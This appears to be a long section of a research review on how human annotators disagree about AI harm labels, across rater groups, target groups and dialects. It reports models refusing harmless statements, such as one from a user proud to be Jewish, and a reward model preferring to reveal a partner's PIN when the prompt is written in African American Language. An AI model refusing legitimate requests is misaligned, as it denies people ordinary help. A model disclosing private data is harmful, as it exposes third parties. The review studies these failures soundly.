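How much a minority loses when developers pool votes depends on which harms divide annotators. Few studies break agreement down by harm category, and those that do asked people to judge different things. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), people with disabilities labelled chatbot answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated answers about mental health. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) and *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements of users' requests instead of answers.

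The next table covers agreement among people only. It includes PKU-SafeRLHF, which has no published agreement figures for individual harm categories.

| Source | Annotators and task | Overall agreement | Least agreement | Most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two of four annotators per answer; 525 answers; harmful or safe | Cohen's kappa 0.31 | Pity (0.09), erasure (0.18) | Physical harm, stereotyping |
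| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Three psychiatrists; 360 answers; eight quality scales | ICC 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale | Suicide and self-harm | ADHD |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Clinicians; conversations about suicide risk; structured rubric | Inter-rater reliability 0.77 | One harm only | One harm only |
| Li and colleagues | 100 people; 150 requests; harm from 0 to 100 | No single figure | Medium to fairly high harm | Either extreme |
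| Ferrao and colleagues | Two or more annotators; 225 difficult requests; harmful or safe | Cohen's kappa 0.55 | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| Ji and colleagues | Crowdworkers, reviewers, managers and researchers, compared in pairs | Raw agreement 83.8% to 88.2% | No breakdown | No breakdown |

The statistics differ too much for a ranking across rows. Comparisons within a row are safer, though they have problems of their own.

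### Pity, erasure and stereotyping

DisaBench divides disability harms into twelve categories. These include pity, which covers answers that treat disability as a tragedy or glorify people for living with it, and erasure, which covers answers that ignore a disability where it matters. Kim and colleagues gave three language models 175 prompts, some hostile and others ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Four annotators with experience of limited mobility, neurodiversity, mental health conditions or low vision disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers (27.2%).

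Kim and colleagues argue that annotators disagree about pity and erasure because disabled people themselves do. They consider vague guidelines a less likely cause, because the same guidelines produced agreement on physical harm. Their explanation is plausible, since anyone can see the danger in telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check an egg, but whether a sympathetic answer is patronising depends on who reads it.

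The figures are weak evidence for a ranking. The kappa for pity is based on 33 answers and the kappa for erasure on 30. The margin of error for pity is at least 0.4 in either direction, wide enough to include the overall average of 0.31.

Kappa's sensitivity to rare labels also affects the order. Annotators disagreed most often, on 33% of answers, about denial of rights and about advice on identity, such as encouragement to hide a disability. The rate was no higher for pity, so annotators gave the same label to at least two-thirds of those answers. Kappa for pity was low partly because one label dominated. In the stereotyping category, about half of the hostile prompts produced a harmful answer, and a near-even split tends to raise kappa.

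In *StereoTales* (2026), people and language models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were, and the people typically disagreed with one another more than the models did. This is compatible with the high agreement about stereotyping, because annotators can agree that an answer stereotypes disabled people without agreeing on how harmful that is. A preference label may depend on the judgement of harm, particularly when both answers contain a stereotype.

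A fifth person settled the 143 disputes in DisaBench, judging 57 of the answers harmful and 86 safe. This person had experience of testing AI systems for failures but not of living with a disability. The harm rate was 17.5% among the agreed answers and 23.6% once the disputed ones were included. The rule for handling disputes makes a large difference:

| Rule | Share of the 525 answers that count as harmful |
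|---|---|
| Both annotators must call the answer harmful | 12.8% |
| A fifth person decides disputes | 23.6% |
| One annotator is enough | 40.0% |

The fifth person judged 40% of the disputed answers harmful, more than twice the rate among agreed ones. Dropping disputed examples, as the original release of HelpSteer2 did, would have removed 57 of the 124 harmful answers. This may understate the loss, because Kim and colleagues report that the fifth person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose disability matched the category.

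### Borderline requests

To find disagreement, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 versions, mostly from the middle of the range. People's ratings varied most for requests at 0.4 to 0.8 on the model's harm scale from 0 to 1. One of these was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm, which could come from a student writing an essay or from someone planning to hurt themselves.

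Some of the pattern comes from the scale itself, because individual ratings cannot vary much when their average is close to 0 or 100. There is also very little data at the extremes, with only one or two requests from each end of the range. Still, the finding fits the idea that people disagree most when a request could be read as either innocent or dangerous.

The researchers also found that people rated requests as more harmful when they involved child harm, self-harm or crime, and as less harmful when they involved psychological or social harm. These features of a request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. They predict how severe a request seems, not how much people disagree about it. But they do suggest that, in a pooled vote, someone who considers psychological harm serious is more likely to be outvoted than someone who considers child harm serious.

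Ferrao and colleagues studied hidden intent more directly. They chose requests that a safety classifier rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, and asked annotators to write down what the user wanted before judging the harm. Annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.55, which is fairly high for requests selected for their difficulty. When they disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring points on a four-point scale, such as "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful".

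These annotators disagreed more with the earlier labels, matching the original verdicts in WildGuardMix, the public dataset that supplied the requests, only 72% of the time. Most mismatches involved adversarial requests, which often hide their purpose inside a story or a role-play. The classifier was trained on WildGuardMix labels, so the requests it had trouble classifying probably include an unusual number of labelling mistakes. The mismatch rate for the whole dataset is likely to be lower.

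### Severe harms

Annotators may agree less on minor harms than on severe ones, and results from PKU-SafeRLHF hint at this. Ji and colleagues trained a filter on its labels, and the filter found 64% of severe harms but only 47% of minor ones, although the two were about equally common. Annotators may have labelled minor harms less consistently, or minor harms may be harder for a filter to recognise.

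The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm and least about answers on ADHD, even though clinical guidelines for ADHD are less prescriptive. The paper attributes this to psychiatrists' different tolerances for risk and different views on how firmly a chatbot should direct someone in danger. Psychiatrists' average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the differences were consistently in one direction.

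Yet clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* agreed well about the same harm, with a reliability of 0.77. They used a rubric to score specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot checked if the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The psychiatrists also had a shared rubric, but they scored general qualities. Scoring specific behaviour probably helps, because two clinicians can agree that a chatbot never asked about suicidal thoughts even if they disagree about how directive it should be.

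The difference in reliability may not be due entirely to the questions. The conversations about suicide risk varied a great deal in quality, and reliability statistics rise when the material varies more. An AI judge rated 27.8% of the behaviour it assessed in those conversations as best practice and 21.8% as having high potential for harm. A fair test would have the same clinicians rate the same answers with both rubrics.

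Experts can disagree too. In the medical data behind *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians agreed moderately on whether answers were harmless and less on whether they were accurate, even though accuracy might seem more objective.

The most consistent pattern is that people agree more when the harm is visible in the text and less when it depends on unstated intent or on how a particular reader will take the answer. Severity predicts agreement less well, because people can still disagree about the right response to a severe topic, as the psychiatrists' ratings show.

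### Why agreement in PKU-SafeRLHF looks high

Agreement in PKU-SafeRLHF ranged from 83.8% between crowdworkers and researchers to 88.2% between project managers and researchers. If each label was about equally common, the kappas would be roughly 0.68 and 0.76. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had agreed only about 63% of the time.

Several steps in the labelling process would have raised the agreement figures. Annotators saw a suggested label and an explanation from the language model GPT-4 before giving their own label, so two people who followed the suggestion would agree without judging the answer independently. GPT-4 and then human reviewers checked samples from each batch. A batch was sent back for relabelling if fewer than 80% of the sampled labels passed GPT-4's check or fewer than 85% passed the human check.

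The guidelines also told annotators to set aside highly subjective questions, questions that needed specialist knowledge and pairs of nearly identical answers. All three plausibly cause disagreement, so the published figures come from an easier set of pairs than a chatbot's users would produce. The process may well have improved the labels, but it makes the dataset a poor guide to how often people naturally disagree about harm.

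Some disagreement over harm categories is only about which category an answer belongs in. Ji and colleagues found that economic crime and white-collar crime often occurred together, with a correlation of 0.55. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three language models labelled 392 conversations, and the researchers examined 91 cases in which the human majority differed from the model majority. Annotators often picked one category when several applied, such as financial harm but not non-violent crime. Two people who put the same scam in different categories may still reject the same answer, so this kind of disagreement need not weaken a preference label.

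### Agreement with automated judges

The most complete comparison of harm categories measures agreement between a model and human annotators. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and used GPT-4o to label the answers safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of those labels. The next table reports weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when the two labels are close, such as "unsafe" and "ambiguous".

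| Category | Kappa, person and GPT-4o | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Health misinformation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Harmless questions | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Religious hate or provocation | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Offensive language and hate speech | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Political manipulation | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Other misinformation and conspiracy | 0.59 | 0.71 |
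| Ambiguous prompts | 0.56 | 0.61 |

This ranking gives only limited support to the pattern among human annotators. Explicit instructions are near the top and ambiguous prompts are at the bottom, but the differences are modest, and partial credit moves conspiracy and other misinformation from second-lowest to joint highest. Much of the disagreement in that category was over whether an answer was bad enough to count as unsafe.

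These figures also cannot show which categories people disagree about among themselves. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a kappa of 0.67 between annotators but give no breakdown by category. GPT-4o may match people poorly on caste discrimination because people disagree about it, or because they agree and GPT-4o judges it differently.

Mental health is a second example. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's verdicts on about 90 counselling replies matched those of human experts 78% to 87% of the time, but the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39. One reason is that most replies were judged harmful, about nine in ten by one expert's labels.

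Automated judges may also disagree, because they use different definitions of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used three judges and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. One of them, ShieldGemma, checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, while WildGuard's categories include privacy and misinformation.

High agreement between judges is not reassuring if they all miss the same harms. Kim and colleagues ran two automated classifiers on the answers in DisaBench. One caught 1% of the answers that annotators had called harmful, and the other caught 2%. Neither caught any harmful answers outside the stereotyping category, so the two agreed that all the harmful answers about pity were safe.

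### From single ratings to pairs

Nearly all of these figures come from people judging one request or answer at a time, whereas preference training uses choices between two answers. Annotators can agree more or less when comparing two answers than when judging one item.

A lenient and a strict annotator may disagree about whether an answer is harmful but still agree on which of two answers is safer. Annotators may also prefer different answers even when they agree that both are safe, as happened with many pairs of refusals in MultiPref.

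The multilevel model used to analyse ratings makes this more precise. Let I be the variation between answers, S the variation in annotators' general strictness, and E everything else, including personal views about particular answers and random error. Then:

reliability of one person's rating = I / (I + S + E)

reliability of one person's comparison = I / (I + E)

Strictness cancels in a comparison because it affects both answers equally. If I, S and E make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the variation, the reliability is 0.30 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But two answers to the same prompt are usually more alike than answers to different prompts. If this similarity cuts I to a third and leaves E unchanged, the reliability of comparisons falls to 0.20.

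The psychiatrists' consistent biases would therefore matter less in pairwise data if some of them were just harsher than others, but would still matter if one favoured directive answers and another favoured gentle ones. Ratings of requests, as in PluriHarms, are even less direct evidence of pairwise agreement, because people who disagree about whether a request is harmful may still agree on the best reply. Single ratings can suggest which harms will produce contested pairs, but not what share of pairs will be contested.

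### Harms that do not decide the choice

Annotators can also agree on the better answer for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians chose between answers and also gave safety ratings from −2 to +2, so their choices can be compared with their ratings. The analysis covers 5,168 comparisons, nearly all with harmlessness ratings.

| Harmlessness of the chosen answer | Share of votes |
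|---|---|
| Rated higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% |
| Rated the same | 42.0% |
| Rated lower | 4.0% |

The last two rows make up the 46.0% of votes that carried no positive signal about harmlessness. When the two ratings differed, clinicians chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time, so they seldom ignored a difference they had noticed, and ties are the larger problem. In 19.8% of all comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

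A tie between two safe answers does no damage, although the model learns nothing about safety from it. A tie between two harmful answers is worse, because training then rewards the more appealing bad advice. The paper doesn't report how many ties were of each kind. The five-point scale may also have been too coarse to show small differences in safety.

Ties in harmlessness weaken safety learning even if every annotator agrees. Suppose all clinicians prefer the longer of two equally harmless answers. They agree perfectly and the best-fitting reward gap is large, but the reward model learns to favour length. Across the whole dataset, clinicians chose the more harmless answer 54% of the time and the less harmless one 4% of the time. If each vote has equal influence, the net push towards harmlessness is half as strong as it would be if the chosen answer were always the safer one. Having more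 clinicians label the same pairs would not help, since they would probably choose for the same reasons.

The reward model may also learn the wrong lesson from votes that did favour safety. The researchers tested how well different ratings predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure on which 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction:

| Information used to predict the choice | Fit |
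|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| All of these, plus signs of refusal or referral to urgent care | 0.731 |

The first two figures add up to far more than the third, so the safer answer was often also the clearer or more complete one. Once length, clarity and completeness were known, the other information improved the fit by only 0.143. A reward model could therefore predict most choices from presentation and learn little about harm. It would then probably misjudge an answer that is clear, thorough and dangerous. It is unknown how often this would happen, because the researchers did not train a reward model on these votes.

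The division between safety and presentation is debatable, because an incomplete medical answer can be dangerous if it leaves out a warning sign. On the other hand, the same clinician supplied both the vote and the ratings. A clinician who liked an answer may have rated it generously on everything, which would make the votes look more closely tied to safety than they were.

To produce a safer ranking of models, the researchers reversed every vote in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. On these figures, they reversed at most about 6% of votes and left the ties unchanged.

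## Who judges harm, and who is protected

The people who label an answer are often not the people it could hurt. If someone asks a chatbot for jokes about disabled people, disabled people are the target group, and the rater groups are the groups the annotators belong to. Rater groups may judge such jokes differently, and a pooled vote can then override a minority that sees harm. Whether trained models protect some target groups less than others is a separate question, because a model could refuse jokes about every group equally often even though annotators had split over many of them, or neglect one group even though all annotators had agreed.

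### Rater groups in DICES

DICES offers unusually good evidence about rater groups because all its annotators judged the same 350 conversations. The conversations come from people trying to provoke a chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 annotators in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across age groups and ethnicities, and dropped 19 for poor work. The other 104 answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as dangerous content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" verdict from that annotator, and about a third of all verdicts were "unsafe".

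*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Sixteen of the 23 Black annotators (70%) called the reply unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White annotators (36%).

A split like this could decide what a reward model learns. Suppose everyone who called the reply unsafe would choose a refusal over it, and everyone else would choose the reply. The best-fitting reward gap in favour of the refusal then depends on who labels the pair:

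| Annotator pool | Share choosing the refusal | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| All White | 36% | −0.58 |
| 80% White, 20% Black | 43% | −0.29 |
| Half and half | 53% | 0.11 |
| 20% White, 80% Black | 63% | 0.53 |
| All Black | 70% | 0.83 |

However, Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration. With groups of about 25, a few of the 350 conversations would show a gap this wide by chance.

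Their systematic results are weaker. They fitted multilevel models to these conversations and 990 others, with 252 annotators from the United States and India. Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on how often people called a conversation unsafe. Combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators of either sex to give a verdict other than "safe". The estimate for East Asian women rests on few people, since the data included only 24 East Asian annotators of both sexes. Age also seemed to matter, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Older annotators gave fewer "safe" verdicts according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ones according to the caption of the matching graph.

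Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. They divided agreement within each group by agreement between that group and everyone else, using a version of Krippendorff's alpha for both. A ratio of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as they agree with one another.

| Rater group in DICES | People | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
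|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine annotators | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender had no significant effect on their own, and among the broad ethnic groups only Latine annotators stood out. Of these ratios, only the one for White men remained significant after Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for the many tests they ran. They attribute the cohesion of White men to a strong tendency to call conversations safe, which these nine men did almost three times as often as they called them unsafe.

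Asian women agreed more with people outside their group than with one another, so a developer who recruits several Asian women as annotators would not be adding one shared point of view. Agreement was low within every group. Even Latine women, the most cohesive, had an alpha of only 0.24, which means most of the disagreement in DICES is between people of the same background.

The pattern changes with the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed the D3 dataset, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. The ratio was significantly above 1 for most world regions, reaching 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, and age mattered too.

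### How much demographics explain

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the clearest estimate of how much demographics explain the variation between annotators. Across several safety datasets, adding annotators' demographic traits to a multilevel model reduced the unexplained variation between them by 5.25% on average, and adding their cultural region reduced it by 5.08%. The recorded traits therefore left about 95% of the variation unexplained.

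The link between demographics and safety verdicts may be particularly weak in DICES. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared five sets of ratings and found that demographics predicted verdicts poorly in DICES, while age was a strong predictor in a large dataset on toxic comments.

In Homan and colleagues' models, the fixed terms explain 28% of the variation, or 30% when race can interact with the other traits. Demographics probably account for much less than that, because the fixed terms also include the phase in which the team collected the data, and phase was associated with the largest differences in ratings.

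The 5% figure is also limited because it covers general strictness, which cancels out in pairwise comparisons, but not the group × item term, which remains. Black annotators could be no stricter than White annotators on average and still object far more often to the lynching reply. A small effect on strictness therefore doesn't rule out large effects on a few answers, which may be the ones that matter most to the group.

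### Judgements of images in DIVE

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, DIVE, made up of 1,000 pairs of prompts and the AI-generated images they produced. The 637 annotators were spread roughly evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings. Annotators scored how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought other people would find it, both from 0 to 4.

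Overall reliability was 0.24, but this is a poor guide to images in general because the team deliberately favoured items that earlier reviewers had disagreed on. The next table shows how the groups differed. A probability of 0.5 means neither group tends to give higher scores.

| Comparison | Chance that the first group's score is higher, harm to self | Same, harm to others | Average scores, harm to self |
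|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.08 and 0.85 |
| Black and White | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.20 and 0.77 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.97 and 0.96 |

These effects are statistically significant but modest, and the effect of age is negligible. The largest difference between any two ethnic groups was between Black and White annotators. Even so, if one Black and one White annotator each score an image, the Black annotator's score will be higher only slightly more than half the time.

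Some of the difference may come from who appears in the images. The prompts mention women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys, and Black people disproportionately often. Women and Black annotators may have been reacting to images of people like themselves, which would make it hard to separate the effect of who is rating from the effect of who is shown. The narrower gaps for harm to others fit this explanation, since people can recognise that an image would hurt someone else without being hurt by it. They also suggest that the wording of the question can change how much rater groups appear to differ.

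Rastogi and colleagues tested how often these differences would change a verdict by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 items chosen to test for bias, panels of Black, Latine or South Asian annotators each reliably flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the comparison panel passed. White panels missed 17 that other annotators flagged. Women flagged somewhat more items than men in every category. A developer with an all-White panel would reach the same verdict as other annotators on most images but miss a small set, mostly stereotypes.

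The gap between ordinary annotators and trained ones can be wider. Reviewers trained in safety policy had already judged the DIVE images, and the team also ran two automated filters on them. The reviewers and both filters all passed 307 of the 450 bias items (68%), compared with 38% of the sexually explicit items and 35% of the violent ones. Judged against the diverse annotators' scores, they missed bias far more often than explicit imagery. The way the team chose the items exaggerates this, though, because in 366 of the 1,000 cases only the person who submitted the image had called it unsafe and all five trained reviewers had called it safe.

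In DICES, by contrast, the expert was usually stricter than the crowd when they disagreed. The expert rated 30% of conversations unsafe that the crowd's majority rated safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) note this contrast in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier analysis of the DIVE ratings, and suspect that safety policies have gaps around stereotyping. The choice of images could also explain part of the contrast. Neither experts nor crowds are reliably more cautious.

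Image ratings are only indirect evidence about text preference training. An image can convey a stereotype that a written answer would have to spell out, and DIVE's raters did not choose between two answers. The dataset shows that rater groups can rate particular items differently, but not how large the differences would be in a set of preference pairs.

### Which target groups models protect

*Safety Is Not Universal* focuses on the people under attack rather than the people who judge harm. Its benchmark, MiJaBench, contains almost 44,000 adversarial prompts in English and Portuguese, each written to elicit hateful content about one of 16 groups. The researchers tested 14 models: twelve from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026. Three language models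 voted on whether each answer was safe, and their judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of a sample.

Within a single model, the share of safe answers differed by up to 42 percentage points depending on the target group. Averaged over models, the groups that appear in both languages deviated from the overall rate as follows:

| Target group | English (points) | Portuguese (points) |
|---|---|---|
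| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The gap in safe-answer rates between Black and disabled people was about 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese. No group was well protected. GPT-4o mini gave a safe answer to only 28% of the attacks, and Qwen-3-32B to 16%. Average rates of safe answers in English ranged from 7% to 39%, depending on the kind of attack.

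The paper goes too far in saying that these disparities depend solely on the target group. The kinds of attack were the same for every group, but the hostile claims inside the prompts differed. Claims about disabled people may more often be condescending than openly hateful, and even disabled annotators have trouble agreeing about pity. A model could miss such claims because they are subtle, regardless of whom they are about. The benchmark also has no harmless prompts for comparison, so a model that refused every request mentioning Black people would appear to protect them perfectly.

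The researchers attribute these gaps to the groups' uneven visibility in American public debate, where racism against Black people is prominent and contempt for disabled people is not. They think the models absorbed this debate and memorised which groups to defend without learning what makes an answer hateful. They point out that the models protected Mexicans well and Chinese people poorly, though both are frequent targets of xenophobia. The smaller gaps in Portuguese also fit this explanation. But it remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not examine any of the models' training data.

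### Larger models and a left-out group

Gaps between target groups were wider in larger models. As the Qwen models grew from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the average share of safe answers rose from 2% to 16%, and the standard deviation across target groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 31% of attacks on Black people, compared with 7% of attacks targeting mental disability and 8% of those targeting physical disability.

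Part of the increase in spread arises because a model that gives unsafe answers to 98% of attacks has almost no room for differences between groups, as the researchers acknowledge. The spread rose fifteenfold in absolute terms, but relative to the average it roughly doubled, from a fifth to two fifths. Protection for disabled people also improved, though far less than protection for Black people. Model size doesn't fully determine the results, since the smallest Llama model gave safe answers to 36% of attacks with about the same spread as the largest Qwen.

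The team then tested whether training on some groups would help another. They used DPO to tune this small Llama model, which has about a billion parameters, on data that excluded every prompt about Native Americans. In each preference pair, the rejected answer was one of the model's own harmful answers and the chosen answer was a refusal written by Gemini. The share of safe answers on roughly 2,000 prompts about Native Americans still rose from 0.32 to 0.73.

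We would expect this result if the model represents attacks on different groups similarly, so that good labels about some groups also help others. The result is slightly at odds with the visibility explanation, because a group entirely absent from the preference data still gained a great deal.

The test has several limits. The left-out prompts used the same kinds of attack as the training prompts, so the model may have learned to recognise the attacks rather than the hatred. When the team left out the kind of attack that the model handled worst, safe answers rose only from 0.06 to 0.39. The model may also have become more likely to refuse any prompt, and only harmless prompts would reveal this. Native Americans were already close to average, so the result may not apply to disabled people. The team did not compare the left-out group with the groups in the training data, so it is unclear whether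 the gap between them narrowed.

### Why a second audit found much smaller gaps

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models released between 2023 and early 2025. It took its target groups from ToxiGen, a public collection of about 250,000 hostile and harmless statements about 13 groups. The paper reports "adjusted gaps" of up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken-7B, but its full table gives Teuken's largest gap as 0.88.

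Each of those figures is the difference between how often a model refused prompts about a group and how often it would have refused them if that group had the same mix of hostile and harmless prompts as the whole collection. A small figure means only that the mix did little to distort the refusal rates. The figures don't measure how much better a model protects one group than another, so they aren't comparable to MiJaBench's much larger 42 points.

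The share of hostile prompts that drew a harmful answer is a better comparison:

| Model | Best-protected group | Worst-protected group | Mental disability | Physical disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Muslims, 0.04% | Women, 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Mental disability, 0.05% | Jewish people, 0.59% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Jais-7B | Muslims, 1.37% | Women, 3.80% | 2.52% | 2.08% |
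| Airavata-7B | Asians, 2.58% | Mental disability, 8.99% | 8.99% | 3.95% |

In all but four models, the rate of harmful answers was below 1% for every group. Al Hasan and Biswas's figures don't support their conclusion that models consistently protect disabled people less well. Disability was clearly the worst category only in Airavata, a model built for Hindi speakers that often gave harmful answers about every group. Llama-3.1-8B, which MiJaBench also tested, gave harmful answers about disabled people less than half as often as about Black people, while MiJaBench's average ranking puts these two groups in the opposite order.

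The results differ mainly because MiJaBench was the harder test. It took its English hostile claims from the same collection as the audit, but its prompts were designed to get past a model's safeguards and to leave no easy way of engaging politely. The audit used the statements without that pressure and counted an answer as safe if it refused or if it complied harmlessly, for instance by correcting a prejudice. Nearly every model passes such a test nearly every time, which leaves little room for gaps between groups. A model may therefore treat groups almost equally in ordinary use, which the audit better represents, but very unequally when a determined abuser attacks it, which MiJaBench better represents.

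Rankings are also fragile when failures are this rare. Llama-3.1-8B gave about 19 harmful answers about women (0.20%) and four about Muslims (0.04%), out of nearly 10,000 hostile prompts for each group. Changing the judge affected the measured rate more than changing the group did. The model's overall rate was 0.11% with one AI judge and 1.12% with another, mostly because the judges treated answers with disclaimers or partial help differently.

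The audit includes the harmless prompts that MiJaBench lacks. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who had said only that they were proud to be Jewish. So some of what looks like strong protection for a group may be refusals triggered by the group's name, which get in the way when its members want to talk about themselves. Refusing more doesn't reliably make a model safer either. Across the models, the rate of needless refusals on another benchmark, OR-Bench, was unrelated to the rate of harmful answers.

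### Whether disagreement could explain the gaps

Neither study measured annotator agreement, so neither can show that disagreement over labels left some target groups less protected. Al Hasan and Biswas offer much the same explanation as MiJaBench, that safety datasets contain too few labelled examples of abuse aimed at disabled people, but they say model behaviour alone cannot confirm it. Such a shortage would weaken protection even if annotators agreed on every label.

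Disagreement can explain MiJaBench's ranking only if annotators agree more about harm to Black people than about harm to disabled people. The low agreement among disabled annotators in DisaBench fits this explanation. The lynching conversation doesn't, because Black and White annotators were sharply divided over a reply that many Black annotators considered unsafe, yet models defend Black people better than any other group in the table. One conversation can't settle the matter, and annotators probably disagree less about the explicit hatred MiJaBench tests for than about a chatbot's failure to notice a reference to lynching.

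A direct test would train models on equal numbers of preference pairs about each target group, vary only how much annotators agree on those pairs, and then attack the models. Experiments that tune models on labels from separate rater groups come closer to this than either benchmark does, but they vary who supplies the labels rather than how much the raters agree.

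## How reward models treat dialects

A model can protect people unequally because of how they write, even when a request isn't about any group. "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" are the same request, and a safe model should refuse both. Leaving out "is" follows the grammar of African American Language (AAL), which some studies call African American English or African American Vernacular English.

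In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 public reward models judge answers equally well in African American Language (AAL) and in mainstream American English. They took the preference pairs in the RewardBench benchmark and removed those containing computer code, which left 1,843. They converted the prompts and both answers into AAL with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They counted a model as accurate on a pair if it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.

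All 17 models were less accurate on the converted items, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. The largest drops were seven points, as in one model that fell from 82% to 75%.

One reward model preferred a refusal for the mainstream version of the PIN question, but for the AAL version it preferred the answer "1234". A language model trained on such scores would get a higher reward for supplying a PIN than for protecting the partner's privacy. Another reward model made the opposite error, preferring a refusal over a harmless definition of identity theft. The four-point fall therefore includes both lost protection and needless refusal, and it also covers items unrelated to safety.

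The conversion may explain some of these errors. The PIN refusal is long, and the rules filled it with phrases like "deh owner of deh device", while "1234" contains no words to convert. The definition of identity theft is also much longer than the refusal that scored higher. If a reward model lowers the score for each odd spelling, the longer answer loses more, whether or not it is safer.

### Whether models score the dialect itself lower

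A fixed penalty on every AAL answer would cancel out when both answers are in AAL, so Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same text in the two varieties. They used the converted answers and 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them tweets with a mainstream version.

| Comparison | Models favouring mainstream English | Models favouring AAL | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
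| Converted benchmark answers | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Replies to a converted AAL prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Replies to a mainstream prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform preference for mainstream English disappears in pairs written by people. These pairs are an awkward test, though, because the models had to score each tweet as a reply without a prompt. The three strongest preferences for AAL all came from models trained with DPO, whose scores measure how much tuning raised a text's probability. Those scores may mean little when there is no prompt.

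The last two rows show that the models reward replies in mainstream English whichever variety the user writes in. Reinforcement learning on these scores would steer conversations towards mainstream English. AAL speakers wouldn't necessarily object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several English dialects also preferred the less colloquial of two replies when asked how a model should respond.

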